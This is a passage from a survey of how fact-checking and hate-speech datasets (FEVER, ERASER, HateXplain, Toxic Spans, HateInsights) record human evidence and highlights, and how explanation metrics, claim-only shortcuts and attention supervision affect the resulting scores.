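Claims labelled "not enough info" have no recorded evidence. They make up about a quarter of the training data and a third of the development and test sets. Thorne and colleagues needed text to pair with these claims when they trained their own system, so they used either a random sentence from Wikipedia or one from the page that seemed closest to the claim.

The "not enough info" label is difficult to check because there is no record of what the annotator read or what was missing. By contrast, anyone who doubts that a claim is refuted can read the sentences that are supposed to refute it. Officially, "not enough info" means that no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim, but in practice it often means that an annotator spent a few minutes reading the introductions to some pages and found nothing that did.

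*FEVEROUS* partly addresses this by requiring evidence for these claims too. Its annotators record the most relevant information they found, even though it does not settle the question, so a reader can see how close they got.

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, tried to find out how many of FEVER's "not enough info" claims can be settled. They took 150 of these claims for which their own system had found evidence and asked two graduate students whether that evidence was sufficient. At least one student thought it was in more than 70% of cases.

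Requiring only that "at least one" student accept the evidence is a generous criterion. The students gave the same answer for 70.7% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.385. Together, these figures imply that both accepted the evidence in a little under half of the cases. The sample was also not random, since it contained only claims for which the system consistently found something. The system searched the web and DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and not just the 2017 text. FEVER's instructions told annotators to choose "not enough info" when a claim could be verified from other public sources but not from the information provided. Many of the labels that look wrong in this study may therefore be right by FEVER's rules.

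The students disagreed about whether the evidence was enough, which is also what FEVER's guideline required annotators to judge. Atanasova and colleagues' annotators agreed much better on whether shortened evidence was still sufficient, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. However, they had passed a qualification test and were judging existing FEVER evidence with a piece removed, along with similar cases from two other datasets. Noticing that a date is missing from a sentence is presumably easier than deciding whether a handful of web snippets proves a claim.

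### Evidence from an old encyclopedia

FEVER's evidence also depends on one version of Wikipedia. Editors may since have deleted a sentence that an annotator selected, or added one that settles a claim nobody could settle in 2017. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) had to deal with this in *KILT* when they moved FEVER and ten other datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia from August 2019.

For each piece of evidence, they found the same page in the newer copy of Wikipedia and looked for the passage with the highest BLEU score against the original. If the best match scored below 0.5, they removed the item from the development and test sets. This removed an average of 18% of those items across the datasets, excluding datasets that only required linking a name to a page, even though the two copies of Wikipedia were only about two years apart. FEVER's own losses may have been larger or smaller.

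KILT leaves out the "not enough info" claims because every item in it must have evidence in Wikipedia. The omitted claims had no recorded evidence sentences to look for in the 2019 copy, so Petroni and colleagues' matching method could not have shown whether their labels still held.

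## Using FEVER evidence to judge explanations

FEVER began as a test of fact-checking systems, which have to find evidence as well as reach a verdict. Researchers later adapted it to score explanations. A good result on FEVER can show that a system found the right sentences, but not that those sentences led to its verdict.

### The FEVER score

The FEVER score is the percentage of claims for which a system gives the right label and evidence that includes at least one complete evidence set. If the correct label is "not enough info", the label alone is enough. The scoring program uses at most five of the system's evidence sentences per claim.

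Take the claim from the annotators' instructions that George Washington was a soldier born in 1732. Sentence 1 is meant to be one evidence set, and sentences 2 and 3 together are another. Suppose three systems all answer "supported", which is correct:

- One returns sentences 2 and 3 and gets the point. It would still get the point if it added three irrelevant sentences.
- Another returns only sentence 2, which leaves out the date of birth, and gets nothing.
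- Another returns a sentence from a different page, which says that General Washington was born in Virginia in 1732. This proves the claim, but no annotator listed it, so the system gets nothing.

The test set has equal numbers of each label, so a system that answers "not enough info" every time scores 33.33% without returning any evidence. In the 2018 competition, 8 of the 23 teams scored less than that.

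### Irrelevant evidence in the 2018 results

Thorne and colleagues also scored each team's evidence separately from its predicted labels. They calculated precision over sentences, and recall as the share of claims for which the system returned a complete evidence set. The table gives percentages for three of the top four teams.

| Team | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
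|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC (1st) | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL (2nd) | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Papelo (4th) | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |

Nearly four in five of the sentences UCL's system returned were not in the reference evidence. A system that returns five sentences when only one is relevant has a precision of 20%, so UCL's system probably returned close to the maximum number allowed for most claims. More than nine in ten of Papelo's sentences were in the reference evidence, but Papelo still ranked below UCL because the scoring ignored irrelevant sentences and gave no point for a claim when needed evidence was missing.

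This makes sense for a search task but less so for explanations, because someone reading UCL's evidence would have to work out which sentence mattered. UCL's true precision was probably higher than 22%, since the annotators had missed some valid evidence, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

Papelo's score also depended heavily on claims that need no evidence. Supported and refuted claims make up two thirds of the test set, and Papelo returned complete evidence for only half of them, so these claims could have contributed at most about 33 of its 57 points. The remaining points, at least 24, must have come from correct answers of "not enough info".

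### Scores since 2018

*BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) reported a FEVER score of 77.70% and a label accuracy of 80.24%, the highest of any system at the time. The system searches for relevant pages, ranks their sentences, and classifies the claim using the top five. The two scores are 2.5 points apart, so most of the remaining errors were wrong labels, not missing evidence. DeHaven and Scott tuned the ranking to fit as much of the reference evidence as possible into five sentences, and returning fewer would not have raised the FEVER score.

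Recent results with general-purpose language models are lower, but mostly come from small models. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 FEVER claims without further training. Scores ranged from 35% to 49%, depending on the model, the search method and the amount of text the model saw. These scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

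### ERASER's version of the task

DeYoung and colleagues turned FEVER into a test of explanations by removing the search through Wikipedia. The model gets a claim and a Wikipedia text, 12 sentences long on average. It has to label the claim as supported or refuted and mark the parts of the text that justify the label. This version has about 110,000 claims.

Requiring all of a claim's evidence to come from one document removes claims that need two pages, such as the one about the Rodney King riots. It also removes claims for which either of two pages is enough, and these are not especially difficult.

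Claims with alternative evidence sets on the same page remain, but ERASER's token F1 and IOU F1 cannot treat these sets as alternatives. In the George Washington example, all three sentences would count as marked text. If they are equally long, a model that returns only sentence 1 has perfect precision but a recall of 1/3, so its token F1 is 0.5. A model that returns sentences 2 and 3 gets 0.8. Both answers are complete and would earn the same point under the FEVER score.

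DeYoung and colleagues tested four models that first select text and then predict the label from it. Two select individual words and two select whole sentences.

| What the model selects | Trained on human evidence? | Label F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | No | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Words | Yes | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| Sentences (older network) | Yes | 0.691 | 0.540 | 0.523 |
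| Sentences (BERT) | Yes | 0.877 | 0.835 | 0.812 |

The BERT model achieved a high IOU F1 of 0.835 after training on nearly 100,000 claims with human evidence. This shows that it can predict which sentences FEVER's annotators would choose, but not that a model without that training would need the same sentences.

The 0.000 is surprising because people marked about a fifth of the text, so even a random selection of words would overlap with theirs. The model must have selected nothing, or almost nothing, that they marked. DeYoung and colleagues note that training broke down for some models of this kind, which is probably what happened here. Yet the model predicted labels as well as the same model trained on human evidence. It may have inferred them from the claim, which was part of its input.

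### Whole sentences and single words

The most informative comparison in the table is between the word selector trained on human evidence and the older sentence selector. Neither uses BERT on this dataset. The word selector predicts labels slightly better, but its IOU F1 is less than half as high (0.218 against 0.540). The networks differ in other ways, but much of the gap is probably because the reference evidence is marked as whole sentences.

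Evidence passages in ERASER's version of FEVER average about 31 words. If a method marks only the six words that settle the claim in a 31-word passage, its precision is perfect, but its recall is 6/31, so its token F1 is 0.32. Its IOU is 0.19, which counts as a miss. To count as a match, the method would have to mark at least 16 of the 31 words, including many that have no bearing on the verdict.

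Whole sentences are a sensible unit for retrieval. A reader needs the sentence around the word "Hawaiian" to see that it refutes the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island. But marking the whole sentence as evidence gives "the" and "Hawaiian" equal importance, which makes it a poor standard for methods that try to find the words a model relied on. This may be one reason why attention, gradients and LIME matched FEVER's evidence little or no better than random scores did.

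### Verdicts from the wording of the claim

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label FEVER claims without any evidence. The model got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best system from the 2018 competition, which did use evidence, was only about 8 points better.

The main cause seems to be how people wrote the false claims. About a fifth of the training claims are refuted, but this rises to 83% for claims containing "did not", 88% for "failed to" and 90% for "yet to". Thorne and colleagues had discouraged annotators from using "not", and some apparently used other negative phrases.

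A model might also label claims correctly because it learned the facts in earlier training. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler network on the claims twice, once with word representations learned from other text and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the network's success came from patterns in FEVER.

The shortcut also works on the two labels that ERASER keeps, supported and refuted. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, labelled 79.09% of these claims correctly from the claim alone and 92.24% with evidence.

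Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which the claim alone is useless. One original claim, supported by a sentence from Wikipedia, is that Tim Roth is an English actor. They wrote a second claim that Roth is an American actor and altered the sentence to match. Each sentence supports one claim and refutes the other, so a model that ignores the evidence can get only half of the four claim-sentence pairs right. Doing this for 239 original pairs gave 956 in all.

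BERT's accuracy on supported and refuted claims was 86.2% on the ordinary development set and 58.3% on the new pairs. The 2018 winner's classifier fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Two annotators agreed with the labels in 94% of the cases they checked, so the new pairs weren't confusing to people. Some of the models' errors may have come from background knowledge, such as Tim Roth being English, rather than from the wording of the claim, but in either case the models were not basing their predictions on the evidence provided.

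When training gave more weight to claims that go against the usual pattern, BERT's accuracy rose to 61.6% on the new pairs and fell slightly on ordinary claims. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists later methods that reached up to 66.25% on the new pairs, still far below the scores on ordinary claims.

A system can therefore return perfect evidence without using it to reach its verdict. One FEVER claim is that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, and the evidence against it is a sentence stating that he played point guard for them for 13 seasons. A system could find this sentence by matching names, answer "refuted" because the claim contains "did not", and earn the full point. It would still answer "refuted" if the sentence stated that he played only for the Giants.

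The text that researchers supply for "not enough info" claims can create a different shortcut. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on FEVER data that had placeholder text for these claims. The classifier learned to recognise the placeholder, so it scored 1.000 on "not enough info" claims with the same placeholder and 0.000 on those with real but insufficient passages.

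### Language models and their evidence

Language models that have not been trained on FEVER's labels are less likely to have learned its give-away phrases. When Chen and Li removed the evidence from 64 FEVER claims, Qwen output "not enough info" every time. They had prompted it to answer based on evidence, so this was the right response. The result shows that models don't always predict the label from the claim alone, but not that Qwen relies on the evidence when it is provided.

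Chen and Li also showed that the FEVER score can rise without any change in a model's answers. They ranked sentences with BM25, a standard word-matching method, and with a neural network. In one setting, Qwen scored 45.17 when it answered from the BM25 ranking and 48.55 when it answered from the neural one. When they kept the BM25-based answers but submitted the neural network's sentences as evidence, the score rose from 45.17 to 47.04.

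More than half of the 3.38-point improvement therefore came from replacing the evidence after the model had answered. The researchers don't present this as a flaw, since a score that includes evidence should rise when the evidence improves. But it means the FEVER score can't be treated as a measure of faithfulness, because an explanation can't describe how a model reached its answer if someone can swap it for a better one afterwards.

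*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tests the connection more directly by keeping the claim fixed and swapping the evidence. In one experiment, a model generated the right label for about 81% of claims. When the evidence changed, the version designed to choose its label from the evidence alone gave the label that matched the new evidence only about 46% of the time and kept the original label about 23% of the time.

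In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the reference evidence through a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first gave the system a small collection of passages that included the evidence for every supported or refuted claim. It got 9 of 66 such FEVER claims wrong, and in 8 of these cases the model had received a complete evidence set.

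One of the 8 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had the sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic check found no passage supporting the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough info". The system would get no point, although its evidence and reasoning were right.

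When the system had to search all of FEVER's Wikipedia text, it found complete reference evidence for only 54 of the 66 claims, but got 56 verdicts right. So it got at least two verdicts right without complete reference evidence. The model may have used valid evidence that the annotators had not listed, relied on its own knowledge, or guessed. None of these cases would count toward the FEVER score.

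The system also got only 6 of 34 "not enough info" claims right, compared with 24 when it had the small collection. It usually answered "supported" or "refuted" instead. Some of these apparently overconfident verdicts may be correct, since FEVER's annotators often chose "not enough info" after a short search.

Sometimes the model seems to have followed FEVER's rules better than the annotators did. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, which annotators labelled as refuted because Wikipedia calls it science fiction. The model answered "not enough info", which seems right because a film can be both.

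### Written explanations for FEVER claims

FEVER has no written explanations, so in 2020 Stammbach and Ash created e-FEVER by using GPT-3 to summarise the evidence for each claim. *E-BART* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) lists 50,000 training examples and 17,687 development examples in e-FEVER. Nearly a fifth of the training examples have a standard "null" explanation, which GPT-3 produced when it classed the evidence as insufficient.

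e-FEVER's explanations are not human rationales, and a high score for matching them means only that one model writes like another. *EX-FEVER* (2023) is closer to e-SNLI, with 60,000 claims that require several steps of reasoning and explanations written by people.

Brand and colleagues trained a model on e-FEVER to give a label and an explanation together. They scored its explanations with ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, but warned that ROUGE does not necessarily reflect quality. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) repeats the warning.

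For example, one claim is that Janet Leigh was incapable of writing. GPT-3's reference explanation, "Janet Leigh was capable of writing", just contradicts the claim. The trained model's explanation is that Leigh wrote four books between 1984 and 2002, including two novels. This is a much better reason, but the only words it shares with the reference are "Janet Leigh".

Brand and colleagues also asked people to judge claims with and without the model's explanations. With explanations, people accepted false claims 93 times out of 260, down from 122, but rejected true claims 47 times out of 260, up from 34. The explanations improved overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, partly by making people more sceptical of both true and false claims.

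Newer fact-checking systems often produce evidence that is even harder to compare with FEVER's. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) prompts a language model to write up to ten questions about a claim, answer them from numbered sources, and cite one for each answer. Two good sets of questions may share almost no sentences, so scoring them raises the same problems as scoring e-SNLI's free-text explanations.

### Evidence that is useful anyway

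Evidence can be useful to readers of a fact-check even if it doesn't show how the system reached its verdict, because they mostly want to know whether the claim is true. A sentence saying that Magic Johnson spent 13 seasons with the Lakers settles whether he played for them, even if the system chose its verdict because the claim contained the words "did not". Readers can check the sentence without having to trust the system.

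A user study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), supports this. Participants judged claims with help from an AI system and could open the documents it had used. Some also saw written explanations of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly identified the evidence as the most useful information.

The reply works only if people read the evidence, and it does not help them decide whether to trust the system when they have no time to check. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until July 2019. A system that answers "refuted" whenever it sees "failed to" would have been wrong before Halep's victory and right afterwards. Before the final, people could have caught the error by reading Halep's Wikipedia page. But someone who tested the system only after she won would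 have seen a correct verdict with correct evidence, and would have had no reason to suspect that it would give the same answer about a player who had never won.

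## HateXplain: highlighted words as reasons for a hate-speech label

HateXplain's highlights record only which words people thought justified the label. A reader who doubts a FEVER verdict can check whether the evidence settles the claim, but it is harder to settle whether a post is hateful, because that depends on what the reader thinks the writer meant.

### Finding and labelling the posts

Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They found the posts using a list of words merged from three earlier studies. They left out reposts, duplicates and anything with a link, picture or video, since annotators might not have been able to see what those posts referred to.

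In a trial, 621 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 20 posts each, and the researchers kept 253 of the workers as annotators. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and chose the groups it targeted from a list. The majority decided the label.

| Source | Hateful | Offensive | Normal | Undecided (three different labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 708 | 2,328 | 5,770 | 249 |
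| Gab | 5,227 | 3,152 | 2,044 | 670 |
| Both | 5,935 | 5,480 | 7,814 | 919 |

Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts, so the highlights in hateful posts mostly reflect the vocabulary of one unusual website. A model could also gain some accuracy by recognising where a post came from, since 64% of the tweets are labelled normal, compared with 18% of the Gab posts.

### Who highlighted the words

Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights in a separate step from the labels. If most annotators had labelled a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words or phrases that could justify that label. They were not always the people who had labelled the post.

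Some highlights are therefore one person's reasons for another person's judgement. This can happen even when the original annotators do the highlighting, because they had to justify the majority label. For example, if two people label a post hateful and a third labels it offensive, any highlights the third person adds are supposed to justify "hateful", a label that person did not choose.

These cases would be hard to filter out because, as Mathew and colleagues show in a presentation about the dataset, each label comes with an annotator's ID, but the highlights are in a separate list without IDs. People can find convincing reasons for a label they didn't choose, so such highlights may still be a fair standard of plausibility, but they are weaker evidence of what made anyone think the post was hateful.

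The 7,814 normal posts have no highlights. It is hard to see what an annotator could have marked, since a post is usually normal because it contains nothing hateful, much as an e-SNLI pair is neutral because of something the premise lacks. But explanations would be especially useful for these posts. Suppose a model labels "My Eastbridge neighbours brought us soup" as hateful because it has learned to associate "Eastbridge" with abuse. An explanation that highlighted "Eastbridge" would reveal the problem, but there are no human highlights to compare it with.

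Mathew and colleagues test for this kind of error using labels instead of highlights. They measure how well a model separates normal posts that mention a group from hateful or offensive posts that don't, then combine the scores for ten groups, giving more weight to the lowest scores. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the language model BERT scored 0.709 when trained on labels alone.

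### Turning several people's highlights into one reference

To train a model's attention on the highlights, Mathew and colleagues needed a single set of weights for each post that added up to 1. They recorded each person's highlights as a 1 for every marked word and a 0 for every other word, and took the average. They then applied a softmax, a standard function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of 1. If a is a word's average, its weight is:

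weight = exp(a / τ) / (sum of exp(a / τ) over all the words in the post)

The temperature, τ, controls how far the weights concentrate on the highlighted words. Here is an invented five-word post with three annotators:

| | Eastbridge | people | are | filthy | vermin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
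| Average | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Weight, τ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Weight, τ = 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

With a temperature of 1, "people" and "are" together get about a quarter of the weight, although nobody marked either. Unmarked words get even more weight in longer posts. If all three annotators marked the same five words in a 23-word post, the other 18 would still get 57% of the weight. Lowering the temperature fixes this but exaggerates small differences between annotators. At a temperature of 0.2, "vermin", which has three marks, gets more than five times the weight of "filthy", which has two.

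Mathew and colleagues tuned the temperature on their validation set, so the final weights are partly a training choice. No annotator said that one word mattered five times as much as another. For normal posts, the researchers gave every word the same weight as a placeholder, so those weights don't reflect human judgement.

Token F1 and IOU F1 need a yes or no for each word instead of a weight. Muscato and colleagues describe the usual approach as keeping the words that a majority of annotators marked, with a threshold of 0.5 on the average. In the example, that leaves "filthy vermin". If only two people highlighted a post, a word that one of them marked has an average of exactly 0.5, so whether it counts depends on how the researcher treats ties.

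### Scores for models trained only on labels

Mathew and colleagues calculated their explanation scores with ERASER's code. The table shows their results for models trained without the highlights. CNN-GRU and BiRNN are older kinds of neural network, and one version of BiRNN has an attention layer. For BERT, the attention scores are averages over its 12 attention heads.

| Model | Word scores from | Accuracy | Token F1 | IOU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
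|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | LIME | 0.627 | 0.385 | 0.167 | 0.648 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BiRNN | LIME | 0.595 | 0.361 | 0.162 | 0.605 | 0.421 | −0.051 |
| BiRNN with attention | Attention | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN with attention | LIME | 0.621 | 0.386 | 0.162 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
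| BERT | LIME | 0.690 | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |

BERT has the highest accuracy, 0.690, which is not very high given that a model that always answered "normal" would get about 0.41. Its attention also has the highest token F1 and AUPRC in the table, but its IOU F1 is only 0.130, lower than that of any of the older networks.

The gap between the token F1 of 0.497 and the IOU F1 of 0.130 comes mostly from how the two measures treat scattered words. Suppose a post reads "Eastbridge people are filthy vermin and we should run them out of town", and people highlighted "filthy vermin" and "run them out". A model selects "Eastbridge", "vermin", "run", "out" and "town". Three of its five words are among the five that people highlighted, so its token F1 is 0.6. But "vermin" is only half of "filthy vermin", which just misses the threshold for a match, and "run" and "out" are each a third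 of "run them out". None of the model's spans counts as a match, so its IOU F1 is 0.

People tend to highlight whole phrases, but attention scores each word separately and nothing in particular makes it favour phrases. BERT's AUPRC of 0.778 suggests that it usually ranks the highlighted words near the top, so its low IOU F1 is poor evidence that it gave weight to the wrong words. BERT also splits rare words into pieces, so an unusual insult that counts as one word for the older networks can be a span of several pieces for BERT. This may be why its IOU F1 is lower than theirs even though its token F1 is higher. Low IOU scores are not inevitable on this dataset, since Muscato and colleagues report scores of around 0.5 for several newer models trained on the highlights.

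### Why five words

Mathew and colleagues took each model's five top-scoring words as its explanation, because people had highlighted about five words per post on average (5.47 in hateful posts and 5.48 in offensive ones). The average post has 23 words, so five words chosen at random would get a token F1 a little over 0.2. All the models in the table score clearly higher.

Selecting a fixed number of words is convenient but limits the scores. If people highlighted a single slur and the model selects it along with four other words, precision is 1/5 and token F1 is 0.33. If they highlighted ten words and the model selects five, recall is at most 1/2 and token F1 is at most 0.67. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that, for most explanation methods, selecting every word above a score threshold matched the highlights better than selecting a fixed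 number.

The rule of selecting up to five words fails completely for very short posts. One post in HateXplain has only three words and states that the writer hates Arabs. The rule selects the whole post, whichever words the model relied on, so the explanation's sufficiency is automatically 0.

The negative sufficiency scores mean that the older networks were, on average, slightly more confident when given only the five words LIME had chosen than when given the whole post. The rest of the post apparently did little to support their predictions and sometimes weakened them, as one would expect if the models respond mainly to a few abusive words.

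Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME gives more faithful explanations than attention. For BERT trained on labels alone, though, LIME does better on sufficiency but attention does slightly better on comprehensiveness.

### Slurs and the word list

The three most common content words in the highlights of hateful posts are a slur for Black people, a slur for Jewish people and a word for Muslims. At least one of them appears in 30.02% of hateful posts. In the highlights of offensive posts, the top three are an insult based on disability, an insult for women and the word "white", and at least one of them appears in 47.36% of offensive posts.

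Mathew and colleagues searched for posts with a word list, which favoured posts containing explicit terms that annotators could then highlight. These figures therefore don't show that people usually express hatred with slurs. The same search also found the 7,814 normal posts, so a model that labelled a post hateful whenever it contained a listed word would very often be wrong. The dataset has many examples of suspicious words used harmlessly, but no highlights to show what made them harmless.

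*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) used methods from search-engine research to find a wider range of tweets. Its annotators agreed more about tweets that contained known hate words. This suggests that a word list selects easier cases, so HateXplain's highlights are probably more consistent than those for a broader sample would be. The annotators also gave reasons only when the evidence was explicit, so even this broader dataset has no rationales for much of the hate that a word list would miss.

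Highlighted slurs also don't justify one label over another very well. "Vermin" could be a reason to call a post either hateful or offensive. The Eastbridge post is hateful because it attacks a group, and the highlights show this only if the annotator also marks "Eastbridge people". Mathew and colleagues give a real example in which the writer accuses Jews of exploiting the Holocaust and wishes Hitler had killed them. People had highlighted several of the words that most influenced BERT's prediction, but BERT labelled the post offensive instead of hateful.

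### Implied hate, context and reclaimed words

The invented post "Funny how things go missing whenever an Eastbridge family moves in" accuses a whole group of theft without using an abusive word. An annotator could highlight "go missing", "Eastbridge family" or the entire sentence, but none of these states the accusation. The reader has to infer it, as with the e-SNLI pair about the race dog.

Muscato and colleagues give the example of a real joke that uses a slur for people from Pakistan. The question is what their favourite clothing brand is, and the answer is a pun on "jihad" and the name of a sportswear company. Highlighting the pun shows where the joke is, but not the implication that Pakistanis support terrorism. A model that marked the pun only because it was a strange word would get the same score as one that marked it for its meaning.

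*HateXScore* (2026), which proposes a way to score written explanations of hate speech, groups HateXplain with datasets of explicit hate, in contrast to datasets such as Latent Hatred that focus on implicit hate. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, is designed to record more of the reasoning. It classifies implicit hate by three rhetorical strategies and pairs each highlighted span with one of them. The strategy label isn't a full explanation, but it gives a reader some idea of how the words are supposed to be hateful.

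Sometimes the reason for a label is not in the post. Mathew and colleagues list the lack of context as a limitation, since their models had no access to the writer's profile, gender or earlier posts. The annotators also had little context. They judged the text with usernames removed, so they could not know or highlight the writer's identity, even if it would have changed their judgment.

This is a particular problem for reclaimed words, which outsiders use as slurs but members of the group use among themselves. Mathew and colleagues note that African Americans use one slur for Black people as an everyday word online, and that insults for women are common in rap lyrics. They wanted a separate "offensive" label partly because such language often isn't hateful.

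A model can't earn credit from the highlights for recognising a reclaimed word. A friendly message that annotators correctly label as normal has no highlights. If they mistake it for abuse, they will probably highlight the reclaimed word, and a model that makes the same mistake for the same reason will get a high score for its explanation. The studies of writing in African-American English showed that annotators do make this kind of mistake.

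### Toxic Spans and HateInsights

Two other datasets show how much the highlights depend on the instructions. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the toxic parts of comments from the Civil Comments platform. *Understanding hate speech* (Arshad and Shahzad, 2024) introduces HateInsights, an Urdu dataset modelled on HateXplain.

| | HateXplain | Toxic Spans | HateInsights |
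|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 20,148 | 10,629 | 11,781 |
| How researchers chose them | Word list | Earlier raters had judged them toxic | Hashtags and keywords |
| What people had to mark | Words that could justify the label | Toxic sequences of words | Words responsible for the label |
| Posts with a harmless label | 7,814, without highlights | None | 2,415, without highlights |
| Approximate share of text marked | 23% | 9% in training set, 4% in test set | 20% (hateful posts) |

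Toxic Spans raters were asked which parts of a comment were responsible for its toxicity, and then told to extract the toxic word sequences. This request is narrower than HateXplain's. Someone justifying the label "hateful" might well mark "Eastbridge people", even though a group's name is not itself toxic. Most of the toxic spans in the training set are single words, and the most frequent, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times.

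Up to seven raters highlighted each comment, and the reference contains the characters that a majority of them highlighted. Raters could instead tick a box, either because the comment was not toxic or because all of it was. Both judgements contribute no highlights, even though they are opposites. Disagreement can also leave a comment without a reference. For example, if one of three raters highlights "despicable", another highlights "piece of trash" and the third ticks the box for the whole comment, no character has a majority.

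The test set includes the comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", which has an empty reference, meaning no words are marked as toxic. On such a comment, a system scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything, so highlighting "despicable piece of trash" would score 0. Many teams reported that their systems did extremely badly on comments with empty references. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) found toxic posts without spans in both datasets it compared, at rates of 6.1% and 1.8%.

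A simple word list also did well in the competition. It contained words that appeared often inside the training set's toxic spans and not outside them, and marking those words wherever they occurred gave an F1 score of 64.98. The median team scored 67.58, the winning system scored 70.83, and marking characters at random scored 12.22.

Some teams instead trained a classifier only to recognise toxic posts and then used an explanation method to find the words it relied on. The best of these scored 59.87, so the word list matched the human highlights better than any of the explanations did. This comparison is a little unfair, because the list was built from human highlights that those classifiers were not trained on. Lists compiled entirely from outside sources scored between 33.07 and 50.98. Still, a system can match most of what people marked without considering the rest of the sentence. Pavlopoulos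 and colleagues note that the longer spans were rarer, depended more on context and were harder for systems to find.

HateInsights is closer to HateXplain. Four students annotated the posts, with three assigned to each, and they highlighted words only in posts that the group had labelled hateful or offensive. Arshad and Shahzad published the definitions they gave the students, under which hate speech attacks a group and offensive language does not. One of their examples of hate speech is a comment that Afghans should not be allowed to hold office. It contains no insult, so an annotator would have to highlight most of the sentence to justify the label.

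Arshad and Shahzad left out posts whose annotators all marked completely different words. They write that such posts were very rare. But these were the posts on which people disagreed most about the reasons, so excluding them makes the remaining highlights look more consistent.

Arshad and Shahzad's best Urdu classifier, combined with an explanation method called integrated gradients, had a token F1 of 0.50 and an IOU F1 of 0.68. On HateXplain, BERT's attention had almost the same token F1 but an IOU F1 of only 0.130. The IOU scores don't show that the Urdu model is five times better at finding phrases, because Arshad and Shahzad divided each post into runs of consecutive words with the same label and compared those runs, apparently including the unmarked ones. They also report a macro-averaged token F1, which normally gives the unmarked words as much influence as the marked ones.

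In PeerJ's *Review History* (2024), one reviewer found this scoring method unclear in two successive drafts. Another asked how the researchers combined differing highlights and suggested examining how the models handled implicit hate. The published paper notes that explicit hate is relatively easy to assess but doesn't report separate results for implicit hate.

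## Training models to match human highlights

Mathew and colleagues collected highlights both to train models and to score them. Some of their models learned from labels alone, while others were also rewarded for paying attention to the words people had marked. Later researchers have used this method, called attention supervision, to make models agree with human highlights far more closely. But the higher scores are hard to interpret, because the training rewards the same agreement that the scores measure.

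### How attention supervision works

A network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes, are positive and add up to 1. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights, called heads. BERT predicts the label from a marker placed at the start of the text, so researchers usually look at the weights this marker gives to the words.

Mathew and colleagues used cross-entropy to compare the model's attention with the reference weights they had made from the annotators' highlights. They added the result to the usual loss for predicting the wrong label:

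attention loss = −(sum over all words of reference weight × log of attention weight)

total loss = label loss + λ × attention loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. For example, the reference for the invented post "Eastbridge people are filthy vermin" might give half the weight to "filthy" and half to "vermin". If the model spreads its attention evenly, each word gets 0.2 and the attention loss is 1.61. If "filthy" and "vermin" get 0.4 each, the attention loss falls to 0.92. Its minimum is 0.69, reached when the attention matches the reference exactly.

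The weight λ sets how much matching the highlights matters compared with getting the label right. Mathew and colleagues tried six values from 0.001 to 100 and chose 100 because the models classified posts best with it. This weight is very heavy, since the improvement from 1.61 to 0.92 would reduce the total loss by 69, while a model that gives all three labels equal probability has a label loss of only 1.1.

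The reference for a normal post gives every word the same weight, so training pushes the model to spread its attention evenly across the post's words.

### HateXplain's supervised models

Mathew and colleagues supervised the attention of BERT and of the BiRNN, the recurrent network with an attention layer. Each cell in the table gives the score without supervision, then with it.

| Model | Word scores from | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
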